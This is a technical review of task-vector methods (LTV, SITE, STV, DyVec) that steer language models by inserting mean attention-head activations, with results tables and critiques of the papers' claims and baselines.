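Saglam and colleagues propose that the LTV works by making the model's last hidden state resemble that of a model doing in-context learning well. To test this, they collect last hidden states from 25,600 prompts at the maximum length and compare them with the unmodified model's states at its training length. They reduce each set to its first principal component, which gives one number per prompt, and measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. A divergence of zero means the distributions are identical.

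| At maximum length | Sparse linear | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1.110 | 1.098 | 0.103 |
| Function vector | 0.572 | 0.646 | 0.223 |
| LTV trained at 41 (or 101) examples | 1.056 | 1.000 | 0.095 |
| LTV trained at 42 (or 102) | 0.984 | 0.952 | 0.037 |
| LTV trained at 56 (or 126) | 0.260 | 0.532 | 0.016 |
| LTV trained at 101 (or 201) | 0.096 | 0.300 | 0.038 |

The numbers in brackets are the lengths for neural-network functions. For the two linear classes, the pattern broadly supports the proposal. The function vector helps somewhat and is closer to the target than the LTVs trained on prompts with 41 or 42 examples, which barely help. The LTVs trained on longer prompts are even closer.

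For neural networks, lower divergence does not reliably go with lower error. The LTV trained at 102 examples has almost the same divergence as the one trained at 201 (0.037 and 0.038), although training so close to the original limit barely changed the error. Adding the function vector leaves the states further from the target than adding no vector. Even in linear regression, the divergence kept falling between 56 and 101 examples while the error hardly improved.

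The measure compares the overall spread of values across thousands of prompts, so it also can't show whether the model gets individual prompts right. A model that swapped the hidden states of every pair of prompts would score a perfect zero while giving wrong answers. At most, the results show that the LTV brings the final states into a normal range. The February abstract attributed the method's effectiveness to this alignment, but the abstract Saglam and colleagues published in July 2025 omits the claim.

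### No visible pattern in the weights

Saglam and colleagues plotted the learned weights as heatmaps and found no meaningful pattern that would show which heads represent a task, though they suggest that any structure may be too subtle to see. The weights always lay between −3 and 3. The paper describes the heatmaps but doesn't include them.

A simpler explanation is that the weights start as random draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, 99.7% of which already lie between −3 and 3. The training has no regularization, so nothing pulls an unneeded weight towards zero. A head that doesn't affect the loss keeps roughly its initial weight, which may well be larger than the weight of a head that matters.

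In the regression experiments, the weights may barely have changed from their random starting values, which have a standard deviation of 1. The paper gives a learning rate of 0.00005 with the Adam optimizer, which typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. Over 2,000 steps, that allows a total change of around 0.1. If these settings are right, a heatmap of the trained weights would look almost exactly like a heatmap of the starting values. The weights could change more in the language tasks, where 120,000 steps at the same rate would allow a change of up to 6, although the main text mentions a lower rate for language. Starting every weight at zero, or penalizing large ones, would make any pattern much easier to find.

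The paper's boldest claim is that training approximates the "true" weights a model uses to represent a task. In an ordinary run, every head's output enters the residual stream with a weight of one, so the model has no other set of head weights to recover. The claim might instead mean that the trained weights reflect how much each head contributes to the task. But the loss depends only on how well the vectors produce correct answers, and quite different weights might do this equally well.

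The training prompts also affect what a weight means. Suppose a head writes $\bar{a}$ to the residual stream on intact prompts and $\beta\bar{a}$ on shuffled ones. Adding $\bar{a}$ with a weight of $1 - \beta$ then restores its normal output on the shuffled prompts. If shuffling the answers doesn't disturb the head, then $\beta = 1$ and the ideal weight is zero, even if the model couldn't do the task without that head. Prompts with no examples would disturb different heads, and so need different weights.

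## SITE: soft selection of heads by gradient descent

SITE, a method by Park and colleagues, also trains one weight for every head, but its weights are easier to interpret than an LTV's. Every weight stays between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5, so differences between heads come from training rather than a random start. The weight also sets how much of the head's own output SITE removes as it adds the mean, whereas an LTV only adds.

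Park and colleagues posted the first version of the SITE paper in July 2025 and published a revised version at ACL in July 2026. SITE now stands for "Soft head-selection for ICL-derived Task Embeddings".

### Mixing a head's output with its mean

Given a query without examples, SITE blends every head's output at the last token with that head's mean activation for the task:

$$a_{\ell j}(p) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha_{\ell j})\,a_{\ell j}(p) + \alpha_{\ell j}\,\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}, \qquad \alpha_{\ell j} = \sigma(\theta_{\ell j})$$

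The trainable number is the logit $\theta_{\ell j}$, which starts at 0.

Suppose a head outputs (2, 0) on the query and its mean activation is (0, 4). At the starting weight of 0.5, the model receives (1, 2) from this head. If training raises the weight to 0.75, the head's new output is 0.25 × (2, 0) + 0.75 × (0, 4) = (0.5, 3).

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss on the correct answer. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixed output. The chain rule gives

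$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_{\ell j}} = \alpha_{\ell j}(1-\alpha_{\ell j})\; g \cdot \big(\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} - a_{\ell j}(p)\big)$$

In the example, the difference between the mean and the output is (−2, 4). If $g$ is (0.1, −0.3), the dot product is −1.4, and multiplying by 0.25 gives a gradient of −0.35. Because the gradient is negative, training raises the logit. The Adam optimizer divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so its first step is as large as the learning rate, 0.2, whether the gradient is −0.35 or −0.00035. The logit becomes 0.2 and the weight becomes 0.55.

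One backward pass gives the gradient for all 1,024 head weights in Llama-3.1-8B. Training takes 400 steps, each on one labelled example, and uses no regularization. Park and colleagues check the loss on up to 100 validation examples every 50 steps and keep the weights with the lowest loss. SITE requires much less training than MTV's search over sampled masks or learning the LTV's weights.

At test time, SITE changes the head outputs only once, at the last token of the prompt. The model then generates the rest of its answer normally. Later tokens can still use the inserted information because they attend to that last prompt token.

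### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Park and colleagues compared SITE with ten other approaches on four benchmarks. The largest is the set of 57 tasks from the function-vector work, which they call the FV benchmark. In ANLI, the model judges whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. MMLU-Pro has difficult exam questions in 14 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has 27 reasoning tasks. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over three random seeds for methods that involve chance.

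| Method | Trained numbers | FV benchmark | ANLI | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | – | 9.9 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 11.1 |
| Ten examples | – | 76.8 | 44.0 | 36.5 | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| LoRA | 3,408,000 | 86.8 | 45.8 | 41.0 | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| (IA)³ | 524,000 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 40.9 | 60.3 | 57.5 |
| Prompt tuning | 82,000 | 75.1 | 33.2 | 10.6 | 33.5 | 38.1 |
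| Function vector | – | 33.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 17.8 | 13.0 |
| Task vector (Hendel) | – | 59.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 42.0 | 41.5 |
| MTV | 1,024 | 73.2 | 34.7 | 34.1 | 42.5 | 46.1 |
| LIVE | 131,000 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 12.9 | 14.2 |
| I2CL | 130 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 46.4 |
| Iterative vectors | – | 42.5 | 31.5 | 9.8 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| SITE, one prompt | 1,024 | 89.7 | 46.4 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 57.5 |
| SITE, 50 prompts | 1,024 | 90.0 | 47.3 | 38.8 | 58.0 | 58.5 |

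(IA)³ rescales activations with learned vectors, and prompt tuning trains 20 artificial tokens placed before the query. LIVE directly trains a vector for each layer. I2CL averages the output of each whole attention block and MLP block, then learns how strongly to add each average. Iterative vectors build up the difference that examples make to a layer's attention output.

SITE beats all the vector-insertion methods by a wide margin on every benchmark. Its average score ties LoRA's, although LoRA trains over 3,000 times as many parameters. LoRA leads by a little over two points on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. Park and colleagues suggest that mean activations may lack the capacity to represent such complex tasks.

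LoRA is a fairer baseline for SITE than prompting with ten examples, because SITE learns from up to 400 labelled examples per task. But the LoRA set-up may not have been the best. Park and colleagues applied LoRA to the query and key projections, which control where heads attend but not what they copy. They also used a low learning rate, because higher ones sometimes made training unstable.

Several of the other baselines are weak too. The function vectors used settings chosen for Llama 2 7B, whereas Hendel and colleagues' task vector was tuned with a search over every layer. LIVE used settings from a visual question-answering dataset, so its poor scores don't show whether a directly trained vector could beat a weighted combination of head outputs.

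The scoring also rewards learning the answer format, because the model's output has to begin with the exact answer. A model that understands a sentence but never writes one of the expected labels scores zero. This explains the 0.0% on ANLI without examples, where guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. Every method in the table works partly by giving the model the answer format.

### Where the gain over ten examples comes from

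On the FV benchmark, SITE leads ten-example prompting by 13 points on average, but the lead is very uneven:

| Task | Ten examples | SITE |
|---|---|---|
| Next letter of the alphabet after a word's first letter | 5.5 | 99.2 |
| Last letter of a word, capitalized | 20.9 | 94.0 |
| Alphabetically first of five words | 21.1 | 89.7 |
| Middle word of five | 33.5 | 91.4 |
| Country → capital | 96.0 | 92.9 |
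| English → German | 76.1 | 68.6 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.4 | 63.5 |

Prompting with ten examples scores below 50% on ten of the 57 tasks. These ten tasks all involve letters, alphabetical order or position in a list, and they account for about 70% of SITE's total gain over prompting. On the other 47 tasks, SITE leads by an average of about 5 points, but it does worse than prompting on ten of the 47. Overwriting many heads may remove information about the query that is needed for tasks like translation.

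In the first version of the paper, prompting caught up with SITE when given 100 examples on three of six tasks, including news classification. But even 100 examples brought only limited gains on capitalizing a word's last letter, choosing the middle word of five, and finding the alphabetically last of five words.

### Other models and running time

Park and colleagues repeated the FV benchmark on 12 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. SITE beat ten-example prompting on every model, by averages of 10.2 to 14.3 points, with the same learning rate and number of steps throughout. Prompt format also made little difference, as SITE's average stayed between 89.0% and 91.2% across five formats on Llama-3.1-8B.

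The first version of the paper also reports total running times, in minutes, for classifying news articles on one graphics card:

| Method | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 15.7 | 156.7 |
| Ten examples | 24.8 | 248.4 |
| SITE | 22.0 | 172.0 |
| MTV | 41.9 | 328.8 |
| Function vector | 269.8 | 411.2 |

Preparing SITE takes 5.3 minutes per task, while training LoRA takes 6.2 minutes, and the two then process queries at about the same speed. Each SITE query takes about a third less time than a query with ten examples, so the time saved makes up for the preparation time after roughly 650 queries.

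SITE's speed advantage over the other two methods is smaller than these timings suggest. Park and colleagues attribute MTV's slowness to an inefficient loop in its original code, and expect that an optimized version would take only slightly longer than SITE. Scoring heads for the function vector takes about 254 minutes, but this happens only once because all tasks share the same heads. SITE needs a new 5.3-minute search for each task, so it would take about as long for 48 tasks.

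### Patching the high-weight and low-weight heads

On every task in the first version of the paper, about 80–90% of SITE's 1,024 weights were near 0 or 1 after training. Rounding each weight to 0 or 1, which turns the weights into a head mask, lowered accuracy on the FV benchmark by only 1.1 points, from 90.0% to 88.9%.

In the revised paper, Park and colleagues used such masks for patching tests on all four benchmarks. They split the heads at a weight of 0.5, which puts about half on each side. They then ran the model without examples and fully replaced the outputs of one group with mean activations. Patching the high-weight heads raised average accuracy from 11.1% to 57.3%, almost as high as SITE with its original weights. Patching the low-weight heads lowered accuracy from 11.1% to 6.2%.

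So the split separates a set of heads whose means help from a set whose means do harm. But each set has about 500 heads, and the test doesn't show how many of them matter, since the accuracy would be the same if 100 heads produced the whole effect and the other 400 had none. A set this large also can't closely resemble a list of 20 FV heads. Keeping only the 20 or 50 heads with the highest weights would show how concentrated the effect is, but no experiment does this.

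The closest test restricts SITE to part of the network. Park and colleagues trained the weights in only one third of the layers at a time and left the other heads alone:

| Layers with trained weights | Heads available | FV benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| First third (0–9) | 320 | 81.5 |
| Middle third (10–20) | 352 | 84.9 |
| Last third (21–31) | 352 | 44.4 |
| All | 1,024 | 90.0 |

The first third and the middle third share no heads, yet each beats prompting with ten examples. Much of what the full set does must therefore be redundant, and a high weight in the full run doesn't mean that SITE needs that head. The poor result for the last third fits the earlier finding that function vectors stop working when too few layers remain after insertion.

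### Borrowing another task's mask

Park and colleagues use a second patching test to check whether different tasks need different heads. They keep one task's query and mean activations but insert those means at the heads selected for another task.

One task is to pick the only adjective from a list of five words, where the other four are verbs. SITE normally gets about 98% right. With the mask from the opposite task, picking the only verb among adjectives, accuracy falls to 3.3%, even though the inserted values still come from prompts that demonstrate picking adjectives.

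The three-word versions of these tasks show the same pattern on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task: pick from three words | Own mask | Opposite task's mask |
|---|---|---|
| The adjective (not a verb) | 97.1 | 1.0 |
| The verb (not an adjective) | 97.1 | 0.5 |
| The abstract concept (not an object) | 99.0 | 2.9 |
| The object (not an abstract concept) | 100.0 | 5.7 |
| The alphabetically first word | 52.9 | 25.2 |
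| The alphabetically last word | 46.2 | 15.7 |

Picking one of the three words at random would give 33% accuracy. A mask that only missed the important heads might lower accuracy to about that level, or to the 14.3% the model scores when picking the adjective without examples. The score of 1.0% suggests that the borrowed mask is making the model pick verbs, which is what the mask was trained for.

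Translation differs in that, in these results, one language pair's weights work about as well for another. In the first version of the paper, which used the unrounded weights, English–French translation scored 81.7% with its own weights, 80.3% with the German weights and 80.0% with the Spanish weights. English–German scored slightly higher with the French weights (71.4%) than with its own (69.3%). The weights for naming a person's occupation, however, cut French to 19.4% and German to 3.4%.

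Larger models show similar effects. With Llama-3.1-70B, the German mask scored 86.2% on French, and the French mask 85.6%. The score for finding the alphabetically last of five words fell from 85.2% to 0.0% with the mask for finding the first. In Qwen3-32B, the worst masks often came from unrelated tasks, such as naming occupations or classifying news, rather than opposite ones.

Park and colleagues conclude that similar tasks share important heads and dissimilar tasks don't, but this depends on what "similar" means. Picking the adjective and picking the verb have incompatible masks, even though both tasks involve the same kinds of lists, words and answers. By most measures, they are as closely related as translating into French and translating into German.

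A task's own mask isn't always the best one for it, either. Finding the alphabetically first of three words scored 52.9% with its own mask but 86.7% with the mask for the five-word version, so the search on the three-word task missed a much better set of heads. Some of the difference between two tasks' masks may reflect which heads each search happened to find.

### The mask carries task information

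A simpler explanation for the opposite-task results is that the mask may carry some of the information about *which* task to perform, as well as where to insert it.

Prompts for the adjective and verb tasks contain both kinds of words, so the mean activations for either task probably include some heads that promote adjectives and others that promote verbs. A mask trained on the verb task would keep the heads that promote verbs and leave out those that promote adjectives, so inserting the adjective task's means through this mask could still promote verbs. Prompts for translation into French and German, however, contain different languages, so the means can determine the language and the masks can be interchangeable.

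An appendix of the revised paper has a direct test. Park and colleagues replaced all the mean activations with random vectors, which contain no information about any task, and trained only the weights. Accuracy on the FV benchmark was 82.9%. The first version has an almost opposite experiment, in which every task keeps its own means but all 57 share one set of weights. Together they give a rough idea of how much each part contributes:

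| What is inserted | FV benchmark |
|---|---|
| Nothing, no examples | 9.9 |
| Each task's means, with one shared set of weights | 75.3 |
| Nothing, ten examples in the prompt | 76.8 |
| Random vectors, with weights trained for each task | 82.9 |
| Each task's means, with weights trained for each task | 90.0 |

With random vectors, the weights alone provide about 91% of SITE's improvement over prompting with no examples. This setup averages 52.1% across the four benchmarks, higher than MTV, I2CL or prompting with ten examples. Park and colleagues call this performance "moderate", which understates it.

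The paper compares the random-vector version to BitFit, a fine-tuning method that trains only a network's bias terms, which are constants added to its activations. The comparison seems right because each layer has 32 random directions, which training can combine into a useful constant. Training can also suppress a head by replacing its output with something irrelevant. As with MTV, inserting zeros would show how much suppression alone achieves.

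The mean activations still add about 7 points on the FV benchmark and on BIG-Bench Hard, and between 4 and 7 on the other two. With shared weights, which can't specify a task, the means alone bring accuracy close to that of the ten-example prompts they came from. The 75.3% may be an underestimate, because the shared weights were trained for 1,000 steps across all the tasks, or about 18 steps per task, compared with 400 for the task-specific weights.

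The letter tasks also suggest that the means don't supply everything. When asked for the letter that follows a word's first letter, the model is right only 5.5% of the time with ten examples. The means come from prompts of this kind, on which the model almost always fails. SITE still reaches 99.2%, so training the weights must account for most of the difference.

Averaging over 50 prompts instead of using one raises SITE's average score across the four benchmarks by only one point. In the first version of the paper, Park and colleagues took this as evidence that the choice of heads matters more than collecting many examples. But however few prompts supply the means, training the weights also uses new labelled answers, which could explain why averaging has so little effect, as it could for MTV.

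SITE can therefore be described more cautiously as a small form of fine-tuning that starts from useful vectors. It is just as practical under this description, but the description weakens the claim that the weights show where the model itself stores task information.

### Why a weight near 0 or 1 may mean little

Park and colleagues suggest that weights reach extreme values because inserting a mean at a given head consistently helps or consistently hurts. They note that nothing in the training explicitly favours extremes. The choice of optimizer could also explain the extreme values, but this explanation is inferred from how Adam works and not from an experiment on SITE.

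Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so the weight of a head with a tiny but consistent effect moves about as fast as that of a head with a large effect. At a learning rate of 0.2, about 15 of the 400 training steps, if all in the same direction, are enough to raise the logit from 0 to 3 and the weight from 0.5 to 0.95.

A head's logit can drift far even if the head has no consistent effect, because each step uses only one example and the gradients are noisy. If the gradient were pure noise, the logit would follow a random walk with steps of about 0.2 and typically end up about $0.2 \times \sqrt{400} = 4$ from where it started. A logit of 4 gives a weight of 0.98, and a logit of −4 gives 0.02. By this rough estimate, more than half of irrelevant heads would finish with weights below 0.1 or above 0.9. Park and colleagues observed 80–90%, so noise probably isn't the whole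 explanation, but it could account for many of the extreme weights.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) address a similar problem. They multiply each head's output by a trainable gate between 0 and 1, where 0 switches the head off. A gate can end near 1 because the head is important or because changing the gate has no effect. To tell these cases apart, they first train the gates normally, then continue twice from the same point, once with a small pressure towards 1 and once with a small pressure towards 0. The gate stays near 1 both times for an important head and near 0 for a harmful one, but follows the pressure for an irrelevant one.

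Nam and colleagues tried this on four Llama 3 models. On syntax questions, 63% of heads were irrelevant and about 26% helped. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same pair of fits to find heads behind overconfident errors. The method would work for SITE with little change. A weak pressure towards 0 would remove the mean activations that make no difference and probably leave far fewer than 500 heads.

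The results also varied between runs. Nam and colleagues trained the gates with ten random seeds, and on syntax questions about 70% of heads in each model counted as helpful in at least one run, but only about 1% did in all ten. They conclude that the models contain many overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Park and colleagues ran SITE with three seeds, so comparing the three masks for each task would be an easy way to check whether SITE's choices are more stable.

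## Sensitivity-aware task vectors: choosing the inserted values as well as the heads

MTV and SITE both use fixed inserted values, the mean activations, and train the choice of heads. STV (Ma and colleagues, November 2025; published at AAAI in March 2026) instead picks the heads with a fixed score and then searches for the best value to insert at each one.

Ma and colleagues were partly motivated by two problems they observed with MTV. Repeated runs selected inconsistent sets of heads, and some of the selected heads had little or no effect on the model's predictions. They give no figures for either observation, such as the overlap between two runs or the number of heads without an effect. Both are plausible, though, because MTV's search is short and it draws the final set at random. If a head doesn't affect the loss, the search doesn't consistently raise or lower its probability of being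 selected, so chance decides whether it ends up in the set.

The instability may not matter for accuracy. When Huang and colleagues ran MTV with five random seeds on VizWiz, the standard deviation was only 0.4 to 0.9 points. They used the seeds to vary the order of the examples, and it isn't clear whether each seed also had its own head search. If it did, quite different sets of heads worked about equally well, which would make the selected heads weak evidence of where the model represents the task.

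### Ranking heads by how far their outputs move

STV's score measures how much a head's output changes when examples are added to the prompt. Take $T$ queries. For each query $q_t$, run the model once on the query alone and once on $c_t$, the same query preceded by four examples. The sensitivity of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ is the average distance between its two outputs, taken before the output projection:

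$$\bar{\Delta}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert a_{\ell j}(c_t) - a_{\ell j}(q_t) \big\rVert_2$$

Suppose examples move a head's output from (1, 0) to (4, 4) on one query, a distance of 5, and from (2, 1) to (2, 2) on another, a distance of 1. The head's sensitivity is the average of these distances, 3. STV keeps the $K$ heads with the highest sensitivity.

The score takes little compute and involves no random search, so the same prompts always give the same heads. But it doesn't account for the direction of the change. A head that moves by (3, 0) on one query and (−3, 0) on the next scores 3, the same as a head that moves by (3, 0) both times, even though the first head's average change is zero. A head that copies details from whichever examples happen to be in the prompt could therefore rank very high. The score also doesn't measure whether the change affects the answer.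 Hojel and colleagues had already found, in their image model, that inserting means at the positions whose outputs varied most clearly with the task worked worse than inserting them at random positions.

Ma and colleagues support the score with heatmaps. The most sensitive heads look the same with 100 samples as with 500, but differ between datasets (VizWiz and OK-VQA) and between models (Qwen-VL and Idefics2). This shows that 100 samples are enough to estimate the score, but not that high-scoring heads are good places to insert values.

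### A search over cluster centres

Ma and colleagues collect each selected head's outputs from many prompts with examples and use k-means to group nearby outputs into $M$ clusters. STV's candidate values are the cluster means, so each one averages the head's outputs over a subset of the prompts. With $M = 1$, the only candidate is the ordinary mean activation.

With 16 candidates for each of 64 heads, there are $16^{64} = 2^{256}$ possible combinations. That is still far too many to try, so STV uses REINFORCE, as MTV does. Each head $k$ has a logit $\theta_{km}$ for each candidate $m$, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

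$$p_{km} = \frac{e^{\theta_{km}}}{\sum_{m'} e^{\theta_{km'}}}$$

To train the logits, the experimenter draws one centre $m_k$ for every head, overwrites the heads' outputs with these centres, and computes the loss on a labelled example. The reward $r$ is the loss with its sign flipped. STV then normalizes the reward using a running mean $\bar{r}$ and a running standard deviation $\sigma_r$, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero. For one example, the training objective is

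$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = -\,\hat{r}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_{k m_k}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

A gradient step changes the drawn centre's logit in proportion to $\hat{r}\,(1 - p)$ and each of that head's other logits in proportion to $-\hat{r}\,p$, where $p$ is the probability of the centre that the logit belongs to.

The running mean is a baseline, which Hojel and colleagues' search apparently lacked. Suppose a head has four candidates at a probability of 0.25 each, and a draw gives a loss of 0.5 when the loss has recently averaged 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The draw was unusually good, but the raw reward of −0.5 pushes the drawn centre down by 0.375 and the other three up by 0.125 each. The normalized reward is (−0.5 + 1.5) / 0.5 = 2, which pushes the drawn centre up by 1.5 and the others down by 0.5 each. Dividing by the standard deviation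 keeps the steps a similar size whether a task's losses vary by whole points or by hundredths.

A lot of noise remains because every head receives the same reward, so a good centre at one head can be penalised for bad ones at the other 63. The running mean also covers all the training examples, so a hard question lowers the reward of whichever centres the search drew for it.

After training, STV uses the most probable centre at each head rather than sampling one. The selected heads are fully reproducible, but the inserted values may differ between runs. Ma and colleagues don't report how often two runs choose the same centres, even though their criticism of MTV makes that check necessary.

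### Results on five datasets

The table gives percent accuracy on the two question-answering datasets and on three classification datasets covering textures (DTD), flowers, and birds (CUB). The averages are recomputed from the individual scores.

| Model | Method | VizWiz | OK-VQA | DTD | Flowers | CUB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | No examples | 35.2 | 57.8 | 55.1 | 55.2 | 56.5 | 52.0 |
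| Qwen-VL | MTV | 45.6 | 60.5 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen-VL | STV | 58.3 | 61.9 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 72.9 |
| Idefics2 | No examples | 31.3 | 52.4 | 88.7 | 82.8 | 88.7 | 68.8 |
| Idefics2 | MTV | 52.5 | 53.0 | 89.1 | 83.8 | 89.8 | 73.6 |
| Idefics2 | STV | 60.6 | 54.1 | 92.5 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 76.8 |

STV scores highest in every comparison, with a large lead on VizWiz. Ma and colleagues report incorrect averages for seven of the 16 rows in their full table, including 72.1 for STV and 68.9 for MTV on Qwen-VL. These errors understate STV's average lead on Qwen-VL, which is 4.8 points rather than the 3.2 they claim.

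The MTV scores are a bigger problem. Seven of the eight that can be compared with Huang and colleagues' results are identical, so Ma and colleagues probably copied them rather than rerunning MTV under their own conditions. The exception is OK-VQA on Qwen-VL, where Huang and colleagues reported 62.0% for MTV, slightly above STV's 61.9%.

Huang and colleagues got those MTV scores for flowers and birds with an example of each candidate species in the test prompt. Ma and colleagues write that their own test prompts contain no examples, but their "no examples" scores for Idefics2 on flowers and birds are also identical to Huang and colleagues' scores with examples. Either the STV prompts contained examples too, or the table compares methods under different conditions.

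Another baseline is mislabeled. Ma and colleagues list ordinary prompting of Qwen-VL with 32 examples at 49.8% on VizWiz, but Huang and colleagues reported that score for 25 examples. Thirty-two examples and a query wouldn't fit in the model's context.

None of this accounts for STV's 12.7-point lead over MTV on VizWiz, which is far larger than the variation between seeds. With representative examples instead of random ones, STV rises to 61.9%, but its lead shrinks to 3.8 points.

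The comparison with fine-tuning is no clearer than it was for MTV. On VizWiz, Ma and colleagues list LoRA at 44.3%, well below STV, and "supervised fine-tuning" at 62.0%, above STV. But the 62.0% is Huang and colleagues' result for LoRA.

Later work suggests that choosing heads may be unnecessary. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, train only two vectors on labelled answers. They add one to the input embeddings of the last prompt token and the words that introduce the answer, and the other to the embeddings of the rest of the query. For a model of this size, the two vectors together contain 8,192 numbers, as many as STV inserts at 64 heads. Ding and colleagues compare their method with MTV, STV and SITE, among others, and report that it matches or beats the best earlier methods on multimodal tasks. They conclude that the vectors set the answer format and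 mainly draw out answers the model already holds.

### What the heads and the values contribute

Ma and colleagues split STV's improvement on VizWiz into two parts. Inserting values at more of Qwen-VL's most sensitive heads raised accuracy from 35.2% to 49.2%, a 14.0-point gain that they credit to the choice of location. They then fixed the number of heads at 300 and increased the number of clusters. Accuracy rose a further 9.1 points before levelling off at around 32 clusters.

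These gains add up to exactly the headline 58.3%, but the paper's stated settings are 64 heads and 16 clusters, not 300 and 32. It is therefore unclear which settings produced the main results, and whether STV replaces 6% or 29% of the model's 1,024 heads.

The 14.0-point gain also includes whatever improvement would come from inserting the same kind of values at *any* 300 heads, because the 35.2% baseline is the model with nothing inserted. Ma and colleagues report no test with random heads or with the least sensitive ones, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from selecting good heads.

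Still, if the 49.2% came from plain means, as seems likely, it beat MTV's 45.6% without any training on labelled answers, which suggests that the means themselves carry useful information. However, Ma and colleagues may have chosen 300 heads by looking at VizWiz accuracy.

Replacing more than about 300 heads sharply reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues attribute this to untargeted intervention disrupting the model's reasoning. The score suggests a more specific reason, which is that low-ranked heads produce nearly the same output with examples as without them. Their mean outputs therefore add little about the task, but overwriting these heads still erases information about the particular picture and question. The number of heads alone can't explain the drop, because SITE's masks replaced about 500 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and worked well.

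Ma and colleagues attribute the 9.1-point gain to clusters preserving task detail that a single mean would blur. But after training, STV inserts the same centre at each head for every query. It replaces the mean over all prompts with the mean over some of them, and discards the other clusters. The search does add training on labelled answers. Choosing among 32 candidates at each of 300 heads allows $2^{1500}$ settings, more than MTV's $2^{1024}$ masks. Park and colleagues got high accuracy from random vectors by training only the weights, so a search over values could plausibly do something similar. Inserting a randomly chosen centre at each head would show how much of the gain depends on the search.

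### Search time

Ma and colleagues report that STV finds its head locations in 88 seconds, compared with 6,000 seconds for MTV. The 88 seconds is credible because running 100 queries with and without examples takes 200 runs, or 98 seconds at the 0.49 seconds they list per inference.

But the comparison sets STV's fast step against MTV's slow one and leaves out the time for STV's own REINFORCE search over values. The 6,000 seconds (100 minutes) also looks high, since MTV's 3,200 runs would take about 26 minutes at 0.49 seconds each. The inefficient loop that Park and colleagues noted in MTV's code may account for the rest.

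### DyVec: slices that cut across heads

*Beyond Demonstrations* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also changed what gets inserted, but kept MTV's search over locations. Its method, DyVec, uses equal slices of a whole attention layer's output as its units instead of heads. It takes this output after the projection, when the heads' contributions are already summed.

Suppose two heads contribute (1, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 2, 2) to the residual stream. The layer's output is their sum, (1, 0, 2, 5), which DyVec might cut into (1, 0) and (2, 5). The second slice combines contributions from both heads. DyVec uses as many slices as heads by default, but the slices don't correspond to individual heads.

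DyVec is meant for very small datasets. With eight labelled examples, Cai and colleagues build eight prompts, each using a different example as the query and the other seven as demonstrations, and average the layer outputs at the last token. They then use REINFORCE to learn which slices to insert, training on the same eight examples. They also try both overwriting the original output with the slices and adding the slices to it, at one, two or four times the normal strength, and keep whichever gives the lowest training loss. Their printed algorithm uses the raw negative reward and one mask per step, so it lacks the correction that STV's normalization provides.

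The table shows average accuracy over six classification tasks and three language models of about 7 billion parameters.

| Labelled examples | Examples in the prompt | LoRA | DyVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51.2 | 39.8 | 55.5 |
| 8 | 56.1 | 46.3 | 60.9 |
| 16 | 65.0 | 52.7 | 65.1 |

DyVec's advantage over prompting is about five points with eight examples and disappears with 16. With eight examples on Llama 2 7B, DyVec averages 60.5%, compared with 58.3% for MTV and 45.5% for function vectors. Much of its lead over prompting on that model comes from detecting sarcastic headlines, where prompting scores 24.0% and DyVec 49.0%. Guessing between the two possible labels would score about 50%, so DyVec seems to make the model produce a valid label but not recognize sarcasm. DyVec does much worse than prompting at generating antonyms (49.8% compared with 69.1%).

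Cai and colleagues also compared rotated prompts with randomly shuffled ones. For Qwen2 and DeepSeek, the scores they list for rotation are copies of their results for ordinary eight-example prompting. Replacing these with DyVec's scores from the main results still leaves rotation ahead.

The most useful experiment for understanding head selection varies the size of the slices, using three of the tasks:

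| Slices per layer | Llama 2 | Qwen2 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (the whole layer) | 59.8 | 43.5 | 56.3 |
| Half as many as heads | 63.3 | 64.2 | 62.6 |
| As many as heads | 65.2 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| Twice as many as heads | 65.8 | 68.3 | 65.2 |

Accuracy keeps rising when there are more slices than heads. With equal numbers of each, slices also beat actual head outputs by 0.8 to 2.7 points. Cai and colleagues think this shows that the projected output captures interactions between heads, but the projection only adds the heads' contributions, and differences this small could come from noise in the search, since they report no repeated runs. A safer reading is that cutting across head boundaries did no harm. If arbitrary slices of a layer's output steer the model as well as whole heads do, successful steering is weak evidence that the selected heads are the units in which the model represents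 the task.

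## How the methods differ and what a chosen head shows

The six methods differ in which heads they use, how they weight those heads, what they insert and how they learn. No two rows of this table differ in only one column.

| Method | Values inserted | Weights allowed | Insertion | Heads used | Labelled data per task | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector (FV) | Sum of mean activations | 0 or 1 | Added at one layer | 10 to 100, about 2% | 100 ten-example prompts for the means, 25 shuffled prompts for scoring | None; a ranking by effect on the correct answer's probability |
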